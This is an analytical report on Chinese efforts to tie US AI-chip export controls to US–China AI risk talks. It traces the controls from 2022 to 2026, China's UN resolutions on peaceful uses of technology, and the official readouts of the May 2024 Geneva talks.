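# Chinese efforts to put US chip export controls on the agenda of AI risk talks

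## Background: the chip controls, the AI talks and official summaries

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), along with the machines and software for making them. Since 2023 the two governments have also talked occasionally about the dangers of AI, such as misuse by terrorists or weapons that act without human control. Chinese officials and scholars have often responded to proposals for such talks by bringing up the chip restrictions. American specialists disagree about why, and about how to respond. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden administration, thinks Beijing treats Washington's wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions, the news site Domino Theory reported in May 2026. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider making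 such a concession in exchange for a safety pact.

### What the chips are for

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. To train one, engineers run trillions of words through it, measure how badly it predicts each next word, and change all the numbers slightly to reduce the error.

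In January 2025 US officials set a regulatory threshold for AI models at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. One Nvidia H100, a chip that Washington restricted in 2022, performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak, so one chip would take over 3,000 years to reach the threshold. Fifty thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take about two months. Companies also need these chips to run the finished model for its users, which is called inference.

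Memory is the other bottleneck, because a fast processor sits idle if data reach it slowly. Manufacturers therefore stack memory chips and place the stack beside the processor. Without this high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a chip loses much of its value for AI.

### The controls, from 2022 to 2026

The first rules date from 7 October 2022. They required companies to get a licence to send China advanced computing chips or equipment for its advanced chip factories, according to *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), an announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. For Chinese-owned factories, officials would apply a "presumption of denial", meaning they would refuse a licence unless the applicant persuaded them otherwise.

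The limit for chips depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the altered versions in China as the A800 and H800. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

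On 17 October 2023 Washington closed this gap. Officials dropped link speed as a criterion and restricted any chip that exceeded a limit on either performance or "performance density", roughly the computing power per unit area of silicon. They also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever their branches were, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) sets out. Nvidia designed another chip to comply with the new limits, the H20, which had fewer computing cores but fast memory that suited it to inference.

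Chinese firms could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in very large volumes before December 2024, because neither the 2022 nor the 2023 rules restricted it for China as a whole, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced new controls on HBM and on 24 types of chipmaking equipment (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). It also made 140 additions to the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations to which Americans may not ship controlled goods without a licence.

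The second Trump administration then tightened some controls and loosened others. In May 2025 it scrapped a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. It required a licence for the H20 that spring, then approved sales in August on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In July it lifted licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. The Congressional Research Service notes that some former US officials objected, saying Washington had previously rejected Chinese efforts to negotiate on such terms. The US government had not treated the controls as negotiable when a Chinese diplomat complained about them in 2024, but it had begun to bargain over them by the summer of 2025, when China reportedly asked for relief on memory chips.

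On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced a larger relaxation of the controls, under which Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25%, which it collects as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). In January 2026 the Department of Commerce replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of this class, but more advanced chips stayed off limits. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), applicants must show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, that the buyer screens its own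 customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product.

Much of the delay in delivering the chips was on the Chinese side. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Chinese customs blocked the shipments, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Stan gives the allowance as up to 75,000 chips for each buyer; James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts it at up to 100,000, most of which the buyers have to keep outside the mainland. James dates the first deliveries to August 2026, under import licences that Beijing grants one at a time. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips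 to China* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Any account of Beijing's motives has to explain why it protests against the denial of chips and then holds up the ones on offer.

### The dispute over the controls and its vocabulary

The United States argues that it should slow China's progress in advanced chips and the AI they make possible because China would use them to build better weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. China objects that Washington overstretches the idea of national security to suppress Chinese high-tech industry. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun made this objection in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a state news agency report on a further US rule that November.

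A neutral name for the practice is technology denial, which covers export controls, investment bans and pressure on allies to do the same. Chinese officials prefer "technology blockade" (技术封锁), which suggests a siege. They also use 限制打压, "restrictions and suppression", which news agencies have translated more mildly as "restrictions and pressure". Neither phrase refers specifically to chips, so a reader has to work out from the context whether the speaker means chips, investment rules or the whole of US technology policy. Chinese officials also like to criticise US policy by quoting the Biden administration's own slogan, "small yard, high fence". The administration used it to mean strict controls on few things, and repeated it in December 2024 in the announcement that added the 140 organisations to the list.

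The right to development matters more to the Chinese argument because it turns a commercial grievance into a claim of principle. The UN General Assembly recognised this right in a declaration of December 1986, with only the United States voting against. Under the declaration, every person and all peoples are entitled to take part in and benefit from economic, social, cultural and political development, and states have a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to it. Chinese diplomats reason that development now requires AI and AI requires chips, so a state that withholds chips is obstructing development, contrary to that duty. The argument has obvious appeal for poorer countries that also lack computing power, but its legal basis is weak. The declaration is not a treaty and does not mention export controls, and states have long restricted trade in goods with military uses without conceding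 that this infringes anyone's right to develop.

### Who talks to whom

Diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. Track 1 is between governments. Track 2 involves only private experts, such as professors, retired generals or company scientists. Track 1.5 mixes the two, usually with the officials attending in a personal capacity. In practice, some meetings don't fit neatly into one category. At a "political dialogue" in Beijing on 12 November 2026, the Chinese participants came from government departments, think tanks and universities, while the Americans came from political parties, business and what Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) calls the strategic community. The Chinese side fits Track 1.5, but the American side looks closer to Track 2.

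How much a remark counts as evidence depends on this distinction. A Chinese official in a Track 1 meeting speaks on instructions and commits the government. A Chinese scholar at a Track 2 conference doesn't commit anyone, but many such scholars work at institutes close to the state and may be repeating the official line or testing an idea that officials want tried without risk to themselves. Outsiders can seldom tell which.

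Official contacts on AI have been few:

| Date | Meeting |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Presidents Biden and Xi, Woodside, California |
| 14 May 2024 | First government talks on AI, Geneva |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima |
| 14 May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi open a summit in Beijing |
| September 2026 | First AI dialogue of the Trump period, within the eighth round of trade talks, United States |
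| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi's state visit to Washington |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November |

The trade negotiations of 2025 fall in the long gap in the middle. Chips came up there, but AI safety was not their subject.

### How to read a readout

Outsiders know these closed meetings mainly through readouts, the summaries that each government publishes. Officials write them for their own public, their superiors and third countries, and they include what they want known and leave out what would embarrass them or limit their options. A readout is therefore good evidence of the position a government wants to be seen taking, but weaker evidence of how the conversation went or how long anyone spent on a given point.

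In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Its purpose was to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), and the two sides would also open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, mentioned the channel too. But he described the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). (Bessent spoke of "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred word for AI in general.) The incident channel is fairly certain because it appears in both accounts. Only the Chinese account mentions benefits and only the American one mentions testing, so these points are better evidence of what each government wanted from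 the dialogue than of what they had agreed.

Xinhua did not mention chips in that report, but they may still have been raised. Someone may have brought them up and met a refusal that neither side wanted to publish, or the subject may have come up only in the trade talks. An omission is stronger evidence that a subject was not raised when the author had a reason to mention it, as when a ministry that normally publicises its protests reports none. An outright denial is stronger still. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the US trade representative said that chip export controls had not come up, as Stan reports. This is only the US account, but it is a definite claim that China could have contradicted.

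Spoken accounts call for more caution than written ones. On 20 November 2026 Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The wording was Bessent's own, in an interview after the return to Washington, whereas officials of both governments would have negotiated the wording of a joint statement.

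Chinese readouts also rely on set phrases, some of which carry almost no information. One is "candid, in-depth and constructive", which China's commerce ministry used to describe the September trade talks, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xinhua used the same phrase for the political dialogue in November. At most, "candid" is a hint that the two sides disagreed openly.

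Other phrases are more exact. 表明严正立场 means "stated its solemn position"; 严正 combines sternness with a claim to be in the right, and some translators prefer "stern". Chinese officials use the phrase to put on record that they objected on principle. It ranks below 严正交涉, "solemn representations", the term for a formal diplomatic protest, for which the ministry may summon an ambassador. It also lacks a warning like the one Guo attached to the November 2026 statement, when he said China would take "necessary" steps to protect its interests. The phrase contains no request for a response and no offer of a trade.

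The best-known use of the phrase in this field is in China's summary of the Geneva talks, which applies it to US "restrictions and suppression" in AI. In *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary published by the Singapore institute RSIS, Manoj Harjani takes this as a clear reference to export controls. He is very probably right, but this is an inference, since the quoted words do not mention export controls.

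### Four grades of linkage

In negotiations, linkage means tying one issue to another. Reports that China "linked" chips to AI safety can describe anything from a complaint to an ultimatum, and the scale below helps distinguish them. The scale was created for this report, and its example sentences are invented, not quotes from Chinese officials.

| Grade | What the speaker does | Invented example |
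|---|---|---|
| 1. Protest for the record | Objects to the controls and asks for nothing | "China firmly opposes the American restrictions on chips." |
| 2. Request to discuss | Asks to put the controls on the agenda | "The next round on AI risk should also take up export controls." |
| 3. Precondition | Refuses to talk until the controls change | "We cannot discuss AI risk while the chip restrictions remain in force." |
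| 4. Offer to trade | Names a safety commitment and its price | "If Washington licenses these chips, we will let foreign experts test our most advanced models." |

A statement's grade depends on what would happen if Washington ignored it. After a protest (grade 1), the talks would go on as before. After a request (grade 2), they would go on with one side dissatisfied. After a precondition (grade 3), they would stop. An offer (grade 4) would lapse, along with the safety commitment it included. A higher grade means that the speaker ties chip controls more tightly to AI risk, but not that the statement is more hostile. An offer is the friendliest of the four, since it is the only one that would give the United States something in return. If Washington accepted such an offer, the result would be the "chips for safety" bargain that Mallaby has in effect proposed from the American side.

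Many statements fall between grades. An official may say that the restrictions "damage the atmosphere" for cooperation, which sounds like a threat to walk out but commits the speaker to nothing. The cautious approach is to give a statement the lowest grade its words support, and to raise it only if the speaker names a consequence or the government acts on one. Beijing can be explicit when it wants to be. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A similar suspension over chips would be grade 3.

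The scale does not cover bargains in which neither side offers anything on AI safety. The July 2025 exchange of US chip-design software for Chinese rare-earth magnets was very effective linkage, but it falls outside the scale because it did not involve AI safety.

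## The UN resolution on peaceful uses of technology, from 2021

China was already contesting export controls at the UN in 2021, two years before Presidents Biden and Xi discussed AI at Woodside. It did so in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security and includes all 193 member states. Each autumn the committee debates and votes on draft resolutions, and those that pass go to the full Assembly for a second vote. The resolutions are not binding, but they can keep a subject on the agenda, request a report from the Secretary-General and provide wording for diplomats to quote in later years.

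China brought the resolution to the First Committee because it wanted to argue from the treaties against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which governments discuss there. Australia later complained that the resolution's subject belonged in the Second Committee, which handles economic development.

### Sponsors and votes

China drafted the resolution and found 26 co-sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba, Kazakhstan and thirteen African states, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's list (2021). It was the first arms control resolution China had steered through the UN in 30 years, according to *UNGA committee passes draft resolution submitted by China* (2021), by the state broadcaster CGTN. The UN General Assembly committee approved it on 3 November 2021. Fu Cong, who then ran the foreign ministry's arms control department and later became China's ambassador to the UN, called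 it "the victory of true multilateralism" in a tweet, The Diplomatic Insight reported.

The resolution passed narrowly. In the committee, 55 states voted against it, including the United States. The full Assembly delayed its vote until a budget committee had reported on the cost, according to the United Nations, and adopted the text on 24 December as resolution 76/234. The vote was 78 in favour and 53 against, with 32 abstentions, according to the General Assembly's voting record. Abstentions don't count towards the result, but Britain pointed out that more states had opposed the resolution or abstained (85) than had supported it. Some First Committee texts pass by far wider margins, such as one on preventing an arms race in outer space, which won 177 votes to 2 in December 2025, the United Nations reported.

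China, Russia and developing countries sponsored the resolution. The governments that later objected in writing were mainly the United States and its allies, which run most of the clubs of exporting countries that China was complaining about. Many developing countries must have been among the 32 members that abstained and the some 30 that did not vote, so the split was not simply between rich and poor countries.

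Another reading at the time was that the resolution responded to AUKUS, the pact that Australia, Britain and the United States had announced in September 2021 to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. An observer quoted by Huang in the South China Morning Post called the pact "a typical non-peaceful military exchange". AUKUS may have influenced the resolution's timing, but it doesn't explain the content. The complaint in the resolution is that exporters withhold technology from developing countries, and AUKUS was a plan to supply technology to a rich country.

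### What the Assembly asked for

The resolution itself, the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), has four operative paragraphs, the part of a resolution in which the Assembly asks someone to do something:

1. All states should promote cooperation on technology for peaceful purposes and should not maintain "any restrictions incompatible with the obligations undertaken".
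2. The Secretary-General should collect governments' views, including on "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries".
3. The Secretary-General should report those views to the next session.
4. The next session should have an agenda item on the subject.

The resolution calls on governments to change their export controls only in its opening paragraph, and only where a restriction breaks an obligation that the exporting state has already accepted. A government that believes its controls are lawful can therefore conclude that the resolution does not call for any change to them.

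Chinese officials described the resolution in stronger terms than it uses. The foreign ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian said that it urged countries to remove "excessive restrictions and discriminatory export controls", according to CGTN (2021), but that phrase is not in the resolution. The nearest wording is in the preamble, where the Assembly notes "with concern" that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries persist, and says that export control arrangements should be transparent and open to all states.

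### The argument from the treaties

China's case starts from the weapons treaties. States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return the treaty recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons also contain articles on peaceful cooperation. China infers that exporting countries have a duty both to share civilian technology and to keep weapons from spreading.

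Exporting countries agree on lists of sensitive goods, and on common guidelines for licensing them, in four supplier groups: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses. Each group has between 35 and 48 members, so most countries are affected by lists they had no part in writing. China concludes from this that importing countries should also have a say, and that they should have it at the UN.

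This argument is respectable for nuclear or chemical goods, and Egypt and other developing countries make it too, but it is much weaker for chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty provides for the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful uses of *nuclear energy*. The preamble to resolution 76/234 nearly repeats this phrase but replaces the reference to nuclear energy with "for peaceful purposes", which broadens a right to reactors and isotopes into a right to technology in general. None of the three treaties the Assembly cites obliges anyone to sell processors. A US official could therefore accept the operative demand to drop restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" and keep every chip control in place.

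China has a better point about Wassenaar. The arrangement's members say that it is not directed against any state and does not impede civilian trade, and the United States repeated the first assurance in its comments on the resolution. That assurance is hard to reconcile with the US chip rules of October 2022, which were directed at China by name. But those were national rules, not Wassenaar's, so they show that the supplier groups govern only some export controls more than they show a broken promise.

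### What governments told the Secretary-General

Thirty-two governments and the European Union submitted their views, which the Secretary-General published in June 2022 in the United Nations' report of the same title (2022). China's submission, dated 22 April 2022, is the most relevant here because it names both AI and semiconductors, which the resolution does not. China accused "certain States" of restricting or even blocking normal transfers of technology in areas such as "artificial intelligence, the digital economy, semiconductors", nuclear energy, aerospace and biomedicine. In a separate paragraph, it said these states had tried to cut off China's supply of semiconductor technology and equipment and had pressed other countries to do the same.

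This was more than five months before the chip rules of October 2022, so China was presumably thinking of earlier measures. The United States had put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and the chipmaker SMIC in 2020, and had lobbied the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines.

China also warned in its submission that some states wanted to turn the supplier groups into a new COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China during the Cold War. It proposed a permanent UN process, with options that included annual meetings of the First Committee, a high-level conference every two years and a working group. It also wanted to explore a new global regime, open to all, to discuss "universally applicable export control rules and control lists".

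China did not propose abolishing export controls. It belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and it wrote that the four groups play important roles and that it draws on their lists. It also affirmed each state's "national sovereignty over export controls", wording that American officials could have used too. China has its own controls to protect. China Daily's *China's Export Controls* (2021), the text of a government white paper on those controls, cites the new resolution with approval. A UN body with power over export licences would eventually have had to review Chinese licences, including those for the rare-earth magnets that Beijing used as leverage in 2025.

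Other supporters had different grievances. Cuba wrote mainly about the US embargo, including an estimated $300,000 in losses because its chemical industry could not easily buy better computers and servers. Egypt objected to any attempt to make nuclear cooperation conditional on stricter inspections. Syria and Venezuela complained of sanctions. The coalition's concerns went far beyond chips, which made it useful to China but also means a vote in favour is poor evidence of what a government thinks about chips.

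### The Western objections

The opponents began by denying that the problem existed. Germany said it saw no evidence of undue restrictions. Australia, which has chaired the Australia Group since 1985, wrote that no exporter had ever refused a sale for peaceful use because it collaborated in an export control group. It said these groups only share information and agree on lists, and each government decides on its own licences. The United States said that controls apply to 1% or less of world trade and that it had turned down only a single-digit percentage of licence applications over the decades. The European Union counted 603 refusals in 2019, worth 0.02% of its exports to the rest of the world.

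They argued more broadly that controls make trade possible, because a company will sell a sensitive machine abroad if it trusts that the buyer won't divert it to a weapons programme, and licensing provides that trust. The United States therefore called the supposed balance between non-proliferation and peaceful uses a "false dichotomy". It also cited Security Council resolution 1540, which, unlike the 2021 resolution, binds all states. Since 2004 it has required them to run effective export controls to keep weapons materials from terrorists and other non-state groups.

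Australia's most practical objection was that members of supplier groups, who tell each other which buyers they suspect, would share less if the groups had to admit every state, including those seeking such weapons. Licensing officers would then know less and refuse more applications, so developing countries might get fewer goods. The United States added that a UN body approving licences would replace national decisions with multilateral ones and stop states from imposing their own controls when their security required it.

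These objections are a good defence of the supplier groups but a less convincing answer to what China said about semiconductors. Low refusal rates are weak evidence about controls aimed at one country and a few products, because a small share of world trade can include the machines a whole industry depends on, and companies often don't apply for licences they expect to be refused. The figures also predate October 2022, when the United States adopted a presumption of denial for equipment going to advanced Chinese-owned chip factories. Australia's point that every refusal is a national decision clears the groups of blame but doesn't address China's complaint about American decisions.

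The United States also mentioned AI, citing its use to "surveil populations" as a reason why countries need export controls on emerging technologies. China said in the same report that others were wrongly withholding AI. Neither country proposed talks on the dangers of AI itself.

### The follow-up resolutions

China returned with a new text on 7 December 2022, two months to the day after the first big chip controls. UN General Assembly resolution 77/96 (2022) mentions neither chips nor AI, though it was an obvious place to raise the controls. The drafters removed the words "in accordance with relevant international obligations" from the paragraph on the inalienable right to exchange technology, which made the right sound less conditional. They also added a line on "broad and equitable access to goods and technologies" that matches the opening of the American submission almost word for word,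 apparently to make the text harder for the United States to oppose.

China got little of the substance of its plan. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for 2024 and encouraged states to "continue dialogues". It did not set up a working group, a conference or a regime, or ask for another report.

The third version passed on 2 December 2024, with 27 co-sponsors besides China, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. By coincidence, the United States announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory the same day. SIPRI notes that in all three texts the Assembly expressed concern that export controls were infringing on the right to peaceful cooperation. In November 2024, the First Committee voted separately on one paragraph of the preamble, apparently the one about undue restrictions. States kept it by 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions, according to the United Nations.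 The 2021 plenary vote also had 53 votes against, so China may have won over some undecided states, but it had not reduced the number opposed.

The Assembly adopted the fourth version on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in November that it urged countries to avoid restrictions inconsistent with their own international obligations, according to *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) from the Chinese business news site 每经网. China now calls the resolution a priority of the Global Security Initiative, Xi's programme for reforming international security, but its central request is essentially the same as in 2021.

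The rhetoric around the resolution has sharpened. On the day of the 2026 vote, a state television reporter asked about it, and Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesperson, welcomed the result. He said the resolution had passed with a high vote but gave no figures. He then turned to AI, which he said was developing quickly while the technology gap between North and South widened, and condemned the abuse of export controls and the building of a "tech iron curtain" (科技铁幕), according to the transcript on the Chinese military's news site (中国军网, *2026年12月4日外交部发言人郭嘉昆主持例行记者会*, 2026).

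### How strong the linkage was

China used the resolution to challenge export controls by asking to discuss them, which is grade 2 on the scale of linkage. It asked for a report, an agenda item and a standing dialogue, and offered no new commitment in return. It did not threaten to leave the Nuclear Suppliers Group or to stop talking about weapons if refused.

But China tied the controls to the spread of weapons, not to the risks of AI. The 2021 and 2022 resolutions don't reach even grade 1 for linkage to AI safety. China's April 2022 submission names AI and semiconductors, but it doesn't reach grade 1 either, because it treats AI only as a good that others withhold. Guo's answer in December 2026 comes closer, since he put AI and export controls side by side, but it was at most a protest for the record, because he too presented AI as a benefit that poor countries were missing.

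China had therefore worked out its main argument, that "undue restrictions" violate a right to peaceful technology, before there were any AI talks. This makes it less likely that Beijing invented the grievance to gain leverage in those talks, though it could still have reused an old grievance for that purpose. Even in December 2026, Guo did not bring up the resolution that the Assembly had just adopted when Reuters asked about chip sales at the same briefing. The question was about testimony in Congress by Nvidia's chief executive, who had argued for continued sales of older chips to China. Guo said only that China opposed turning trade and technology into questions of ideology and security.

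## The Geneva talks of May 2024

Chinese officials first raised the chip controls in government talks on AI risks on 14 May 2024, when US and Chinese delegations met in Geneva. The two governments did not hold another round until 2026, after Joe Biden had left office. American specialists therefore often cite the Geneva talks as proof of what Beijing wants from such meetings. Few attendees have described the talks in public.

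### From Woodside to Geneva

The talks originated at Woodside, California, where Presidents Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023, four weeks after Washington had tightened the chip rules. Both governments reported an agreement to talk about AI, but described it differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) gave the purpose as addressing the risks of advanced AI and making it safer. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) described the agreement as one to hold "China-U.S. government talks on AI", with no mention of risk or safety. Xi had named AI alongside climate change as an area for cooperation. The Americans thus expected a meeting about the dangers of AI, but the agreement as the Chinese described it could easily include the supply of chips.

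Xi also complained about the controls at Woodside, though the ministry reported this separately from the agreement on AI. He said that export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's interests, and that stifling its technological progress would "deprive the Chinese people of their right to development". He asked Washington to take "tangible steps" to lift its sanctions. Biden said he would keep preventing advanced American technology from being used against US national security, "without unduly limiting trade and investment". American officials repeated this sentence almost word for word in April, August and November 2024.

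The White House also listed export control enforcement among the subjects the two governments would keep consulting on. China therefore already had a channel for raising the controls, though it was apparently for discussing how the United States enforced them, not whether it should have them.

Xi spoke more sharply in a phone call with Biden on 2 April 2024. He complained of a "string of measures" to suppress China's trade and technology and of ever longer sanctions lists, according to the bilingual readout posted by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office (2024). He said that the American policy was creating risks, though American officials called it "de-risking", by which they meant reducing dangerous dependence on China without cutting off trade. He also said that China was "not going to sit back and watch" if Washington was determined to hold back its high-tech industry and deny it its "legitimate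 right to development".

This was a threat, but Xi did not say what China would do or connect the threat with the AI talks. According to the same readout, the two presidents told their staffs to go ahead with dialogue on AI, drugs and climate change. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Call with President Xi Jinping* (2024) also reported that they had encouraged talks on AI risks. Later that month in Beijing, the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed to hold the first round, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, a Reuters report from the day before the Geneva talks.

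### What Washington ruled out beforehand

In briefings before the meeting, American officials tried to rule out bargaining over chips. One said the goals were "scoped to be focused on risk and safety", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). A senior official said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", Martina and Hunnicutt reported. "Technology protection" is the American term for technology denial, and the chip controls were its most important part. The official also said there would be no technical collaboration or joint research on the most advanced AI.

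The Americans refused to bargain over the controls, but the US official also said that Washington was open to starting a channel to discuss these policies, according to Han's South China Morning Post report, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*. It is unclear whether the official meant a channel within the AI dialogue or a separate one.

US officials had ruled out discussing export controls in advance, and Han reported that the two governments had discussed the agenda several times since Woodside, so the Americans probably expected China to raise the controls. In April, the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, had written that Beijing would prefer to talk about developing AI cooperatively, while Washington cared most about managing the development of high-risk models.

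Both governments were also thinking about how other countries saw them. A second American official told reporters that Washington would have more credibility with much of the world if it seemed to be engaging seriously with China on safety. Tong Zhao, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Han that China hoped to gain insight and influence from international discussions of AI, and to show that it was a responsible power. Neither government needed an agreement to pursue these aims, and the Americans said in advance that they did not expect a joint statement.

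### Who met, and on what agenda

Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting for China. The US chairs were Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff. Each side had roughly nine officials, according to The Japan Times (2024). Harjani described the officials as mid-level in his RSIS commentary.

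China's delegates came from the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services. The American delegates came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Commerce runs the export controls, so the Chinese delegates could complain to it directly.

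China's readout listed three subjects: the technological risks of AI, global governance, and "other issues of respective concern" (各自关切的其他问题). The first two were uncontroversial. SecurityWeek's *China and US Envoys Will Hold First Top-Level Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* reported that China's state news agency had named both in advance. The Americans had told reporters they wanted to discuss how each country defined "risk" and "safety", how it dealt with them at home, and what rules might apply internationally.

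The third subject was the one under which China could raise the export controls. 各自 means "each its own", so either delegation could raise a grievance under this heading without the other having to accept that it belonged in talks on AI risk. Han reported that the US side planned to bring up China's use of AI, because officials thought China's military and security services were using it in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

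The Japan Times reported that officials on both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer. Neither government mentioned this in its readout.

### The two readouts

Both governments published accounts of the talks on 15 May. Yang's department posted the Chinese one on WeChat, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, which reprinted it with an English translation. NSC spokesperson Adrienne Watson issued the American one.

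| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Technological risks of AI, global governance, other issues of respective concern | AI risk and safety |
| Tone | In-depth, professional, constructive | Candid, constructive |
| Main message | AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, and the UN should lead in governing it | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy if all countries are to benefit |
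| Complaint | US "restrictions and suppression" of China in AI | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" |
| Next step | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco | Keep lines of communication open |

Each government reported its own complaint and left out the other's. The White House did not mention export controls, but this is weak evidence that nobody raised them, because American officials had just told reporters that the controls were not negotiable and had little reason to publicise a dispute about them. They did not deny the Chinese account, and a former NSC official later confirmed the complaint, so it is well established that China raised the controls.

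The Americans were just as brief about their own complaint, the misuse of AI. Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in their Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, that Watson did not say what kind of misuse she meant or who besides China was responsible.

In the Chinese text, the complaint is a single sentence between China's views on global governance and a closing paragraph on the opportunities and risks of AI. That placement suggests that the ministry wanted the complaint on record but that it was not the main business of the meeting. Still, the ministry could have summarized an hour-long argument in one sentence, so the readout does not show how long the two sides discussed chips.

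The complaint was probably about more than chips. Keaten and Chan note that Biden had signed an order in August 2023 to restrict American investment in China's AI industry. Reuters had also reported that the administration was planning to restrict access to the most advanced American AI models. The phrase "restrictions and suppression" in AI covers all of these measures, but the chip controls were the largest and the ones Chinese officials complained about most often.

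### What the translations blur

Readers of English versions of the Chinese text can easily miss the third agenda item. Geopolitechs and the state-run Global Times, in *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), both translated it as "other issues of mutual concern". This nearly reverses the meaning, because a mutual concern is one that both sides share. An English reader could conclude that Washington had accepted the chip controls as a common problem, or that the phrase had no particular meaning. The version on the Chinese government's website, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), has "other issues of concern", which is vague but not wrong.

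CGTN translated 限制打压 as "restrictions and repression", while Geopolitechs and the Associated Press chose the milder "restrictions and pressure". Xi had used 打压 on the telephone six weeks earlier, and the official English version translates it as "suppress". The milder translation obscures that Yang's delegation was repeating Xi's complaint in his own vocabulary. The delegates are therefore less likely to have improvised the protest or meant it as a new demand, and it would have been surprising if they had left it out.

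### Did China send only diplomats?

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the NSC under Biden, gives the best-known account of the meeting in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He writes that the United States sent leading technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while China "sent diplomats who complained about U.S. export controls on AI chips". He concludes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, gives a similar account in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), writing that the Chinese side brought "foreign policy experts who were motivated to lift export controls".

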